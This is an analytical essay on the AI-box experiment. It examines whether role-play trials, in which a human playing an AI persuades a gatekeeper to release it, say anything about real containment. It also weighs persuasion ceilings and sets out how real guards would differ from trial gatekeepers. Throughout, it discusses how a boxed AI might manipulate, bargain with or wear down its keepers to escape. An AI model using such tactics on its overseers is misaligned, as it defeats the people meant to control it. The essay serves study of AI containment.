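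To behave as researchers hope, participants have to work out what the study is meant to show. Orne called the cues they use its "demand characteristics". These include campus rumours, the way the researchers recruit people and the procedure itself. In one experiment, he kept people for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button, as if they were about to undergo sensory deprivation. A control group of ten had no button and were told they were only controls. On 13 of 14 measures, the groups differed in the direction expected of real sensory deprivation, although neither group had undergone it.

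*Social control in the psychological experiment* (Orne and Evans, 1965) tested earlier claims that hypnosis could make people harm themselves or others. A hypnotist asked participants to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with their bare hands, and throw the acid in an assistant's face. The experimenters silently lowered a sheet of glass in front of the snake and swapped the acid for a harmless liquid before the throw. Six participants were deeply hypnotised. Six others could not be hypnotised and were told to fake it, and the hypnotist did not know who was faking.

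Five of the six hypnotised participants did everything the hypnotist asked. The sixth became upset at a harmless lizard and never reached the dangerous tasks. All six fakers attempted everything. So did some people who were neither hypnotised nor pretending to be. When the experimenter's manner conveyed that he expected them to comply, five of six attempted both acid tasks, although two of these five refused to touch the snake. In another group, where he conveyed that he expected refusal, three of six reached for the snake and only one attempted the acid tasks. University colleagues who saw the same set-up outside a formal experiment all refused even to take the coin from the acid.

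Nearly all the participants who complied said later that they had felt safe because they believed responsible scientists would not let anyone get hurt. They assumed someone had removed the snake's venom or the assistant would duck. Orne and Evans drew no conclusion about whether hypnosis can make people do harm, and doubted that any experiment could settle the question.

A gatekeeper has even better reason to feel safe than Orne's participants had. They only assumed that the snake was harmless, but the gatekeeper knows that there is no AI. A real guard is more like the colleagues, who had no experiment to reassure them. It is therefore risky to infer that someone who releases the AI in a trial would also release something dangerous.

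Demand characteristics may also work against a release. Orne suspected that they have the most effect when participants pick up the experiment's purpose without quite noticing it. People who see plainly what the experimenter expects may lean the other way in an effort to be honest. In an AI-box trial, the gatekeeper knows the hypothesis and has the declared task of proving it wrong, so some gatekeepers may have refused for longer than they would have in a real facility.

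Orne also noticed that participants tend not to say much about having seen through a study, and experimenters tend not to ask, because such an admission would spoil the data. He called this a "pact of ignorance". Two people who have just spent four exhausting hours on an AI-box trial have a similar reason to believe that it counted. Orne's remedy was an open-ended interview by someone who did not know how the participant had behaved. In an AI-box trial, an interviewer who did not yet know the outcome could ask the gatekeeper what they thought the trial was for.

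His use of fakers suggests another control, which no recorded trial has used. Organisers could ask half the gatekeepers to pretend to be persuaded, without telling the AI player which half, and then show all the logs to outside readers. If the readers could not distinguish the pretenders from the rest, even a published transcript would be weak evidence that a gatekeeper had really been persuaded.

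### Pretending instead of being deceived

*Demand characteristics in psychological research*, on the website Hypnosis and Suggestion, explains that social psychologists often dealt with demand characteristics by misleading participants about the purpose of a study. Orne pointed out that students knew about this practice and therefore distrusted even honest experimenters. One student told him, "Psychologists always lie!"

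Others objected to deception on ethical grounds. In 1967 the psychologist Herbert Kelman proposed exploring an alternative, role-play, in which participants know the truth and act as if the situation were real. Jonathan Freedman replied in *Role playing: Psychology by consensus* (1969) that researchers would only be collecting people's guesses about their own behaviour. Such guesses can be badly wrong. People Stanley Milgram consulted about his obedience experiments expected almost nobody to give a stranger the strongest electric shock, but 26 of the 40 participants in his first published study went to the last switch, believing the shocks were real.

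Defenders of role-play answered that acting out a scene is different from guessing how it would end. In the early 1970s Don Mixon restaged Milgram's experiment with people who knew that the shocks were imaginary. He found that whether they obeyed depended on how clearly the scene showed that the victim was in danger. On this view, role-play can be informative if it reproduces the details that people respond to.

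Freedman's objection applies more strongly to a sceptic who has never played than to a gatekeeper. The sceptic who says "I would never let it out" is making the kind of guess Freedman distrusted. A gatekeeper has to answer an actual opponent for hours, which can cause real fatigue, sympathy or confusion even though the AI is imaginary. But the gatekeeper still has to imagine the consequences of releasing it, and Mixon's results suggest that how vividly they imagine them could change the outcome.

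The best-known role-play in psychology is a warning about how organisers can influence participants. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned student volunteers to act as guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. He planned to run it for two weeks but stopped after six days because guards were mistreating prisoners. Textbooks long presented this as evidence that a situation can make ordinary people cruel. But in 1975 Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi described the set-up to students who had not taken part. About four in five guessed the hypothesis, and most expected the guards to be hostile, so the volunteers could have guessed it too.

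Thibault Le Texier later examined the study's archive and published his findings in 2019 as *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*. The organisers had told the guards how to treat the prisoners and let them believe they were helping to run the experiment, not serving as its subjects. On one recording, the student who served as warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. Zimbardo maintained that the critics had not overturned his main conclusion, but the guards' behaviour is poor evidence of what people do without such prompting. Le Texier could document the prompting because Zimbardo's team had kept its tapes and papers, but outsiders have no comparable archive for most AI-box trials.

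### Role-players as forecasters

Some evidence also suggests that role-play can predict what people will do. Around 1999 the New Zealand company Contact Energy wanted to know how electricity generators would behave in a newly divided market, and had its executives play the managers of those companies. The executives behaved so differently in the role-play from what they believed would happen that the company ignored the exercise. A manager later said that it had turned out to be right, "as we were to find out to our cost".

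Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) compares three ways to forecast the outcome of a conflict. It used six real disputes, including a nurses' strike over pay and artists' demands for government support. Everyone received a description of the dispute and a list of possible decisions. Some participants picked the decision they thought most likely, and game theorists did the same after receiving the material by email. The role-players, most of them students with no special knowledge of the subject, each took one part and acted out the dispute until they reached a decision or ran out of time.

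The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets. "Chance" is the percentage expected from picking at random from the list.

| Conflict | Role-players | Game theorists | Unaided judges | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' dispute | 82 (22) | 50 (14) | 68 (22) | 33 |
| Drug company's policy | 76 (83) | 84 (19) | 34 (68) | 20 |
| Distribution deal | 75 (12) | 31 (13) | 5 (42) | 33 |
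| American football players' pay | 60 (10) | 29 (17) | 27 (15) | 25 |
| Steel investment | 59 (17) | 22 (18) | 29 (21) | 33 |
| Artists' protest | 29 (14) | 6 (18) | 5 (39) | 17 |
| Average of the six | 64 (158) | 37 (99) | 28 (207) | 27 |

Green's statistical tests treat each forecast as independent, but forecasts of the same dispute share its description and its list of options. Counting disputes instead of forecasts is more cautious. Role-players beat the unaided judges in all six disputes, which would happen one time in 64 if the two methods were equally good. They beat the game theorists in five, and winning at least five would happen seven times in 64 on the same assumption. The advantage over unaided judgement is therefore better established than the advantage over game theorists.

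The game theorists had reason to object to the comparison. Green approached 558 of them and received completed questionnaires from 21. Six of those who declined said game theory was not suited to such problems, and the economist Herbert Gintis told him that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher whose earlier studies had supplied the role-play results for four of the six disputes, thought the design favoured the game theorists too much. *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong, 2002) excludes the drug company dispute, in which all the players belonged to one side. In the remaining five disputes, the game theorists were right 28% of the time and the role-players 61%. Armstrong told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that he had worked in forecasting since 1960 and had never seen a method produce such large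 improvements.

*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) reports a larger comparison, covering eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research. Game theorists were right 31% of the time and students using unaided judgement 32%, so the theorists' earlier small lead disappeared. Role-players were right 62% of the time. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also tests forecasters who systematically compared a dispute with similar ones from the past. They were right 45% of the time, so role-play also did better than a serious alternative. But these results all come from Green and Armstrong, who used many of the same disputes, and the findings would be more convincing with more work by other researchers.

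These studies support part of Yudkowsky's case. People who only read about a conflict and imagined how it would end did about as well as chance, which is a reason to distrust sceptics who only imagine talking with the AI. The studies also show how role-play can fail. In the artists' protest, the government gave in to the demands, but only 29% of the groups predicted this. Most of the others chose a similar but different outcome. A forecast like that might still help a negotiator, but an AI-box trial has only two outcomes, so a forecast of one can't be partly right.

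### Exercises about AI crises

Researchers and policy institutes now use role-play to explore how governments and companies might handle advanced AI. In *Intelligence Rising*, which academics have been developing since 2019, players act as government leaders and technology executives while AI advances. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. It reports that races between developers were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

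The organisers describe the game mainly as a way to learn. *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, says that the game lets decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions" and better understand what AI's gradual development might mean. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) went further, reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. The 43 games cannot validate that alarm, because the designers decided how dangerous a race would be when they wrote the rules. The games can show how players respond to such a race, including whether they see the danger and still fail to cooperate.

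The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, runs a tabletop exercise and offers it to other groups. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one session. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, during which the AI became more capable. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler writes that the aim was to understand the dynamics of rapid AI development and learn to navigate them. He admits that he is not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be.

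The assumptions that organisers give the players can decide the result. One participant played two versions of the exercise. In the first, a very worried and competent American government led an agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily. Someone who played only one version might draw a firm conclusion about humanity's chances that the other version would contradict.

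If no player tries something in a role-play, that is also weak evidence that nobody would try it in reality. In an online discussion of *AI 2027*, a critic suggested ways humans might act against a dangerous AI without it noticing. The reply was that none of this had happened in the team's wargames, although this might reflect the players' lack of imagination. A person playing the AI who fails to get out may likewise have missed an argument that somebody else would have found.

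RAND, an American policy research organisation, asks participants to play members of a National Security Council committee advising the president during an AI crisis. It ran one scenario four times, which let the organisers see whether different groups made different decisions. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says that its centre has run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers and test strategies. Such exercises can reveal that nobody in the room knows who has the authority to act, and officials can fix that without knowing how likely the crisis is. An AI-box trial could similarly help a laboratory notice that one tired person could release its AI.

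### Which features matter for the box

Green's results give only limited support to the natural assumption that role-play is more trustworthy when the players have something real to lose and play people like themselves. His students had no stake in the nurses' pay, but 18 of 22 groups arrived at the actual settlement. In one set of sessions on the steel investment, he cast "natural leaders" as the chairman and people who were good with numbers in the financial roles. Five of these eight groups forecast the decision correctly, compared with five of the nine groups cast without such matching. There were too few groups to rule out a benefit, but role-play can work without close casting.

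Stakes probably matter more for the AI box than for a pay dispute. Students can bargain over imaginary money much as people bargain over real money. Releasing a dangerous AI is more like reaching for the snake, because fear of the consequences is the main reason to refuse. Some AI-box gatekeepers risked real money, up to thousands of dollars, which gave them a reason to take the conversation seriously but did not make them afraid of the AI.

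The gatekeepers were reasonably well suited to their role. They played a person who has to decide whether to trust an AI, which is close to playing themselves, although few had any experience of guarding anything. The AI player's role is much further from any human's experience. The trials also had the live exchange between opposing parties that Green and Armstrong credit for role-play's accuracy, which is an advantage over asking people what they would do.

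The AI-box trials can't be checked against a real outcome. Green knew how the nurses' dispute had ended, so he could count how often his players reached the same outcome. Nobody has a record of guards who faced a boxed superhuman AI, so even if we knew how often guards in the trials released the AI, we couldn't tell how far that rate differs from the rate in real facilities.

Researchers could estimate that difference for human persuaders. Companies hire testers to phone their staff, try to talk them into giving up passwords, and record who gives in. Volunteers who had not seen the results could play the caller and the employee under AI-box rules. If the role-played employees gave in twice as often as the real ones, researchers would have reason to discount releases in AI-box trials. If they gave in less often, the trials might understate the danger.

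## How the trials were argued over and cited

Without a comparison of that kind, nobody knows how much weight to give a trial that ended in a release, so readers have had to decide for themselves. Since 2002, some readers have dismissed the trials as a game or a hoax, while academic papers have cited them as an experimental finding.

### First reactions in July 2002

Yudkowsky announced the second release on the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed radical future technologies. Michael Wiik called the exercise ridiculous. Hal Finney doubted the gatekeepers' commitment and wanted them questioned in public, but he told Yudkowsky that the trials were fascinating and that a superintelligence should be far more persuasive than a person.

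Anders Sandberg thought a story could supply the commitment Finney found missing. He suggested a role-playing version to Yudkowsky in which the setting would give people a stronger motive to keep the AI in. It would have a committee of gatekeepers, a watching public, or both. The humans would sit in one room and talk to the AI through a computer. Sandberg feared that his own gaming group would be too easy to persuade, because in their last session they had accepted an offer from a posthuman with a bad reputation. Yudkowsky reported no trial of this kind.

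After Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, many readers volunteered as gatekeepers. He wrote in a follow-up post that it was much harder to find anyone to play the AI, let alone anyone who expected to win. These readers were apparently not convinced that the gatekeeper had the harder job, even though gatekeepers had reportedly released the AI three times.

### Doubts on other forums

In the gaming-forum thread that Byzantine Laser started, gambler1650, who wrote as a scientist, doubted that the trials had happened. gambler1650 argued that statements from both players were not proof, because the players could be one person with two accounts or two people who had agreed to pretend. gambler1650 also thought that anyone who feared an AI's escape and had shown how it could happen would want everyone to know the method.

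Another contributor, Arenamontanus, replied that they knew some of the people involved and found them very sincere, though perhaps wrong or biased. Arenamontanus added that gambler1650 would now have to judge Arenamontanus's credibility too, which was a fair warning because Arenamontanus was vouching for them under a pseudonym.

A colleague of Arenamontanus had offered prisons as a counterexample to the trials, since many prisoners presumably argue for their release but very few get out that way. Arenamontanus thought the difference was that a prison is a system, with checks on decisions and penalties for disloyal staff, whereas a trial depends on one person. Another contributor noted that therapists talk to prisoners without holding the keys. Arenamontanus answered that an AI might not need anyone to open the box, because people could do its work by following advice that seemed harmless.

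In the 2011 discussion *AI in a box*, the user DanielLC defended the trials by arguing that if a human can occasionally persuade someone, a superintelligent AI would do so consistently. Arepo, who had started the discussion, replied that this does not follow, and that Yudkowsky was only trying to show that a release is more likely than people think. Arepo's reading is closer to the claim in the written rules, which is only that a transhuman AI *can* take over a human mind.

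Arepo also wanted a harder test, in which a panel of gatekeepers would have to agree unanimously. Arepo suggested eleven types of member, with beliefs so opposed that no single appeal would suit them all. They included a devout believer, a confirmed atheist, someone who would prefer the world to end, and a stranger picked at random. If each of eleven gatekeepers decided independently and had a 60% chance of agreeing, as in Yudkowsky's five trials, they would all agree about 0.4% of the time (0.6¹¹). The chance could be much higher if they talked to each other, because the first to agree might help persuade the rest.

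RationalWiki, a volunteer-written website that criticises pseudoscience, is harsher. Its page *AI-Box Experiment* alleges that Yudkowsky won against his own "acolytes" and lost to outsiders. The known facts do not support this division. McFadzean disagreed with Yudkowsky about the point at issue, and the third gatekeeper still favours boxing. Elsewhere, the page describes the gatekeepers as random people who had challenged Yudkowsky.

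A second, more important criticism on the page is also accurate. Yudkowsky has updated his rules page in other ways but never added the later trials, so anyone who relies on the rules page will think the AI player won every time.

RationalWiki also questions the assumption that people are open to persuasion, since many hold to dogmas against all evidence. This is a reason to expect that most people would not release the AI, but it does not count against the claim that some gatekeepers can be persuaded.

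By November 2014 the experiment was well enough known for the webcomic *xkcd* to publish a joke about it, in a strip named after the experiment. A man explains that a superintelligent AI can convince anyone of anything, so nobody could keep it in a box. His companion immediately opens the box out of curiosity, and the AI, which liked being inside, makes them put it back. The strip has no human playing the AI and no reported result, so a reader who knew the experiment only from the strip would probably think the name referred to a theory about superintelligence.

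bortels (2015), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, came across the experiment while researching something else. bortels was surprised that any gatekeeper had ever released the AI, because it seemed "fairly self-evident" that this should not happen, and expected to be able to write a reply that would counter every argument the AI players had used. bortels had seen none of those arguments, so in this case secrecy did not prevent the confidence that Yudkowsky had hoped it would prevent.

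### The 2015 exchange on LessWrong

The trials also had critics on LessWrong. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015), the organiser of a reading group said he was leaving because the site taught people to trust thought experiments over real ones. He wanted experimental data on how AI boxing works, how it fails, and how much this depends on the structure of the AI.

A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had run the first AI-box experiments. Mark replied that Yudkowsky had invented a game with rules that favoured the AI and a set-up that had nothing to do with how anyone would really develop or control one. He could not see what it tested beyond two people's ability to outwit each other under arbitrary rules, and he complained that people kept presenting it to him as a reason to change his beliefs.

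The commenter conceded that the evidence was weak. But since researchers can't copy the universe, import a superintelligence and see what happens, the commenter thought weak data were about as much as anyone would get, and that Mark was calling for empiricism while rejecting some of the only data available. This complaint is reasonable if the data are weak only because there are few of them. But Mark objected that the trials measure the wrong thing, and if he is right, more trials of the same kind would not help.

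Another commenter defended the trials on narrower grounds, as an answer to the claim that "no level of competence at social engineering would suffice" for an AI to talk its way out. The commenter argued that if human skill is sometimes enough, nobody can dismiss the danger from superhuman skill. The commenter accepted that the experiment will not interest people who already find the claim silly, or who expect to prevent an AI from becoming so skilled.

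This defence is the strongest case for the trials, but it changes the claim they were meant to counter. The sceptics of 2002 had said only that they could not imagine being persuaded themselves, and another person letting the AI out does not refute that.

A critical reader objected that the experiment cannot do even this much unless it sufficiently reproduces the conditions a real gatekeeper would face. The defender replied that bringing up some other difference between a trial and reality changed the topic. The critic then imagined an experiment with no players, in which a coin toss decides whether the AI gets out. Anyone can object to that design without an opinion on whether boxing is hard. The trials are much better than a coin toss because a gatekeeper's decision depends on the conversation. But the critic was right that questioning the design does not change the topic, because a release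 counts against the sceptics' view only if persuasion caused it.

The same critic complained that an AI player could win by abusing the gatekeeper until the gatekeeper no longer wanted to stay. That is true under Tuxedage's rules but not under Yudkowsky's.

Critics also disagree about whom the rules favour. Mark thought they favoured the AI, while RationalWiki holds that the gatekeeper has nearly every advantage, since he can dismiss whatever the AI says and wait for the time to run out. Both have a point. A release is more impressive as persuasion because the gatekeeper's task is easy, but it reveals less about a facility with better procedures because he must keep listening and can release the AI on his own.

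### How academic papers describe the trials

Some people who took the trials seriously were unhappy that they had only forum posts to rely on. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that anyone who thought Yudkowsky was a crank would think it more likely that he had lied about the trials than won them. It helped that another player had also won a release, but the commenter still wanted "something I can literally cite".

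Arenamontanus wanted a proper, published version of the experiment and explained why nobody had produced one. Many people working on AI ethics had already convinced themselves and preferred to spend their time on other problems, and such a paper seemed unlikely to attract much attention. Arenamontanus thought it might be more useful than they realised, because a surprising number of AI researchers did not know that AI could be hard to control. Arenamontanus may be Sandberg, who later co-wrote an academic paper on confining AI. The forum posts give no real name, but their writer was an academic working on a paper that would have benefited from knowing the AI players' tactics.

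Academics cited the trials anyway. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) write that Yudkowsky persuaded gatekeepers in a role-play to release him "despite a monetary incentive not to do so", and that "this result was replicated by others". They infer that an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence should not be allowed two-way conversations.

The two trials on Yudkowsky's rules page had monetary incentives of $10 and $20. Other players, including Corwin, Tuxedage and pinkgothic, had reported releases by 2016, but "replicated" is too strong a word because none of them could copy what Yudkowsky had done as the AI player. The passage also leaves out Yudkowsky's two losses and those of later AI players. The recommendation about two-way conversations still holds, because a precaution requires only that a release could happen, and Babcock and colleagues cite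 a separate source for their statement that people are vulnerable to manipulation.

A year later, the same three researchers gave a shorter description in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), writing that the AI-box experiment "found that human factors make containing an AI difficult". They no longer mention the role-play, the money or the other players. The sentence appears between two opinions, Ray Kurzweil's that intelligence is inherently impossible to control and Vernor Vinge's that confinement is impractical in the long run. This placement and the word "found" make the experiment look like empirical support for those opinions.

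Their footnote links to Yudkowsky's rules page, where he calls the trials "strictly anecdotal evidence". Readers who follow the link can see how weak the evidence is, but they won't learn there that any gatekeeper refused. The researchers agree that boxing is not a long-term solution, but they want better containers so that people can test advanced AI while working to make it safe.

Hippke and Learned (2018) make a much stronger claim in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*. They consider a message from space that contains an alien AI, which cautious officials run on a computer on the moon with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to destroy it. They write that "current research indicates that even well-designed boxes are useless" and that a sufficiently intelligent AI will persuade or trick its keepers into releasing it.

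For "current research", Hippke and Learned cite a 2016 book on security for the Internet of Things and a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, but not Yudkowsky's trials. The 2012 paper analyses ways of controlling an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. That conclusion is much weaker than "useless", and it rests on argument because there was no superintelligent AI to experiment on.

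Hippke and Learned also give an argument of their own, which needs no evidence about gatekeepers. If the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, they write, it will eventually be free. Suppose that the chance is always *p*. The probability that the AI is still confined after *n* periods is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If *p* is 1% a year, an escape becomes more likely than not after 69 years. But the conclusion depends on *p* staying above some fixed level. If the keepers learned from experience and halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, the chance that the AI would ever escape would be only about 2%. They could also use the bombs and end the experiment. Hippke and Learned themselves consider the overall risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read such a message.

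### Whether the trials turned researchers away from boxing

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on a RAND report about safeguards against superintelligent AI, says that the AI player "often" won the trials. It suggests that these results may have helped convince the early AI safety community that confinement was a dead end and that researchers should concentrate on alignment, which means giving an AI goals that people would approve of. The commentary welcomes the RAND report as an attempt to revive the idea of confinement.

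The trials could have had this effect even if they were weak evidence, because a story about a man who talked his way out is easy to remember. But Yudkowsky had rejected boxing by 1999, before he played any trials, and Alexei already expected a real AI to get past him before he played. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* now gives more weight to the argument that a completely sealed AI would be useless. Babcock and colleagues cited the trials and went on designing containers.

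## The inference from a human persuader to a superhuman one

People who cite the AI-box trials as a warning about superhuman AI rarely spell out how they get from one to the other. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A human player has persuaded a committed gatekeeper to release the AI, using only text.
2. A superhuman system would persuade at least as well as that player.
3. A real gatekeeper would be no harder to persuade than the one in the trial.
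4. Therefore, a superhuman system could persuade a real gatekeeper to release it.

The conclusion follows, but the argument doesn't need premises this strong. A real guard might be much harder to persuade than Tarwedge or datawitch, and the AI could still get out if it were better than pinkgothic or Ra by a larger margin. The balance between the two matters more than either alone:

odds of release from a real box = odds of release in a trial × the AI's advantage ÷ the guard's extra resistance

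Yudkowsky won release in three of five trials, which gives odds of 3 to 2. If a real guard's resistance divides those odds by 100 and a superhuman AI's skill multiplies them by 10, the AI's chance of release is about 13%. If its skill multiplies them by 1,000 instead, the chance is about 94%. The trials give a rough idea of the starting odds, but they involved no superhuman system and no real guard, so estimates of the two adjustments have to come from elsewhere.

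The premise about human players has the most support, especially from Tarwedge's largely public session. Evidence from the secret trials depends on the players' accounts, and one account seems to have changed. In a footnote on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky recalls a gatekeeper who bet $20 against nothing, lost and paid. Unless he means a trial he has never listed, this is the one against McFadzean. But according to his 2002 rules page, Yudkowsky would have paid the $20 if the gatekeeper had kept the AI in. In both versions, the gatekeeper ended up $20 worse off by releasing the AI than by keeping it in, so the discrepancy hardly affects the argument, but it is a reason to prefer records from the time.

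A release also supports the argument only if the gatekeeper let the AI out for a reason that could persuade a real guard, so a release meant to warn the public does not count.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Taken literally, the premise about superhuman systems is modest, because the AI only has to be as persuasive as a hobbyist such as pinkgothic. Existing systems may already be that good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI changed political opinions more than champion debaters did, although it lost this advantage when it had to write at human length and speed. But a real guard may be much harder to persuade than the gatekeepers in the trials, so it also matters how far persuasion can exceed human level.

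*Levels of superpersuasion*, an online essay, ranks how persuasive an AI system could be. The lowest level is a system less convincing than a good salesman, followed by one as persuasive as an ordinary person, a charismatic leader, and someone with an almost hypnotic hold on others. The highest level is complete control of another person's behaviour through words or sounds. The essay considers it unlikely that AI could go beyond matching history's most charismatic leaders and tailoring its appeal to each of many listeners.

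The author's main reason is that intelligence cannot always make up for a narrow channel. The author suggests that a chess program far better than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. An AI in a box also learns about its guard only from what the guard types, which may not be enough. Two computers can show identical screens while running different operating systems, and an attack that works on one will usually fail on the other. The essay quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could construct ten words that would make him kill himself.

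Caplan is probably right about ten words, but a boxed AI could say far more and would be asking for far less. Alexei and Tuxedage exchanged about 13,000 words in one session, and a decent person could come to believe that releasing an AI is right. Human players have also persuaded guards to release them without anything like hypnosis. An AI that could never be more persuasive than a charismatic leader might still get out, though it would fail more often against well-prepared guards. The essay also points out that charisma depends on circumstances. Rasputin had so much influence over the Russian royal family largely because they believed he could heal their sick son. A guard without such a need might be safe from an equally charismatic persuader.

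A commenter on the LessWrong post *Slightly super persuasion will do* gives an evolutionary reason to expect a low ceiling on persuasive skill. Persuading other people has long helped humans reproduce, much more than mathematical skill has, so human persuaders may already be closer to their limit than human mathematicians are to theirs. The commenter is unsure, because language models already argue quite well.

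The post responds to a friend of its author who thought that society adapts to new forms of manipulation and resists them, whereas a computer can be fine one minute and hacked the next. The author replied that dictators have taken over countries with merely human abilities, and that a slightly better persuader could support several ambitious people and concentrate on those who made progress. Neither argument applies well to a boxed AI. Society cannot resist a private conversation until it is over, and the AI has only one guard to persuade, so it cannot choose among many allies.

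Some experimental evidence suggests that persuasiveness levels off as models grow. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, a study with 25,982 participants, found that the largest models were only slightly more persuasive than much smaller ones. According to Bocconi University's summary, a model ten times larger might gain less than one percentage point. But a single message cannot respond to the reader's objections, so the limit could be much higher in a conversation lasting several hours.

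### Listeners whom no argument moves

Other objections concern the listener. If refusing takes no intelligence, a more intelligent persuader may not be any more likely to succeed. A reader of Tuxedage's report wrote that a two-year-old who refuses vegetables can resist a far greater intelligence "through sheer pigheadedness". Tuxedage reminds gatekeepers that being illogical works in their favor.

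The comparison is fair in one respect, since a gatekeeper, like a toddler, can win just by continuing to refuse. But parents whose arguments fail can often distract the child or offer something the child wants more. An adult gatekeeper is also open to appeals that a toddler would not understand, because an adult can follow a long argument, feel guilty about confining something that may be suffering, and worry about patients the AI might cure.

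A rock is the limiting case of a gatekeeper that can't be persuaded. If the box stays closed for as long as something holds down a button, a rock placed on the button will keep it closed whatever the AI types. Yudkowsky would agree, since he argued in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that no argument can persuade every possible mind, and that taking away all of a mind's assumptions would leave a rock rather than an ideal philosopher. The reasoning, in a summary reproduced by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] No Universally Compelling Arguments*, is that minds are physical processes, so in theory one could specify a mind that draws any conclusion from any argument. Yudkowsky's claim about boxing concerns only human minds. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he gives the standard reply to people who propose a box as "Humans are not secure systems".

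A gatekeeper whom no evidence could satisfy would keep a dangerous AI in the box but would be useless for deciding when to release a safe one. If the builders never wanted to release the AI, they would have no reason to give anyone the authority to do so. They need a gatekeeper if they hope to release it once somebody is satisfied that it is safe. A dangerous AI can then get out by appearing to meet that person's standard.

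A sceptic may accept that some argument could persuade them and still be unable to imagine one. Yudkowsky pointed out that failing to think of such an argument after a brief search is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose the sceptic would have a 5% chance of thinking of a winning argument within an hour if one existed. They would then find nothing 95% of the time if it exists and 100% of the time if it does not. The likelihood ratio in favour of there being no such argument is 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, so the failure should hardly change anyone's mind.

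In the forum thread that Byzantine Laser started, Arenamontanus compared preparing for the tactics humans can think of to chimpanzees building a trap for humans that no chimpanzee could work out how to escape. But limited imagination also affects judgements about defences, because people who cannot think of a way to hold a superhuman AI may not have searched for long. Arenamontanus concluded that if we cannot prove any system secure against a superintelligence, we will never know whether our precautions are excessive, prudent or a waste of effort.

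### How a real guard's position would differ

The trials differ from a real facility in ways that favour both sides:

| | In a trial | With a real boxed AI | Who benefits from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a release | The gatekeeper loses some money at most | Possible catastrophe, and punishment for the guard | Guard |
| Choice of gatekeeper | Usually a volunteer interested in AI | Employers can select and train guards | Guard |
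| Authority | One person can release the AI | Employers can require several approvals | Guard |
| Facts of the case | The AI player usually makes them up | Other people can check them | Guard |
| Time | A few hours | Possibly years | AI |
| Benefits on offer | Imaginary | Possibly real money, cures or software | AI |
| Knowledge of the guard | Depends on how well the players know each other | Possibly extensive, if the AI has access to personal data | AI |

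*Levels of superpersuasion* uses cinema to illustrate the difference in stakes between the role-play and a real case. A film of an approaching train reportedly made early audiences crouch in their seats, but much more realistic films have never sent people running for the exits, because audiences know they have come to see a film. The gatekeepers likewise knew there was no AI, while a real guard would not have that reassurance and would have personal consequences to fear. As a commenter on *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* noted, an AI player can remove the risk of arrest from the backstory.

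Like the readers who blamed the releases on a community too open to strange arguments, that essay's author would not use AI safety researchers as guards, and would prefer prison guards or spies trained or selected not to change their beliefs when they hear a new argument. Such people might well hold out for longer, but the same qualities could make it hard for them to recognise that an AI was safe.

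A facility could also test its guards in ways that a trial cannot. One LessWrong user suggested giving them a release button that secretly does nothing, and another improved on this by having the button switch the AI off. The facility could then learn which guards give in, without risking an escape. A capable AI might suspect the trick, but it would have to consider that persuading the guard could get it shut down.

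The AI's ability to offer real benefits could matter more than any of its arguments. *Levels of superpersuasion* points out that people often persuade each other by trading money, status or exciting experiences, and that intelligence alone gives an AI none of these. But builders who keep a boxed AI running presumably want something from it, and the AI can bargain with anything useful enough to justify the risk.

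*My brush with superhuman persuasion* describes a case in which a crowd could offer such benefits. Its author writes the newsletter for Manifold, a site where people bet on predictions with play money, and opened a market there on whether users could persuade the author to settle it as "yes". The author publicly promised to try very hard to settle it as "no", and later put the chance of having done so at 80%. A couple of hundred people traded on the market. Some threatened bad ratings, and the author publicly refused to negotiate with them. Others sent cat pictures or long daily messages. At the end of the month, the author settled the market as "yes", after users had pledged large donations to charity and one of them, Tony, had explained how much the result mattered to a side bet with his son. The donations came to about $4,000, although the author thought people might have given half of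 that anyway.

Yudkowsky's rules would have forbidden the donations. One commenter objected that anyone willing to spend $4,000 could have bought the result, so it showed little about persuasion in general. That is a good criticism of the experiment as a test of persuasive skill, but a real AI might also be able to buy its release. The more important difference from a real case is that settling a play-money market as "yes" endangers nobody, so a guard who feared a catastrophe should want far more than $4,000.

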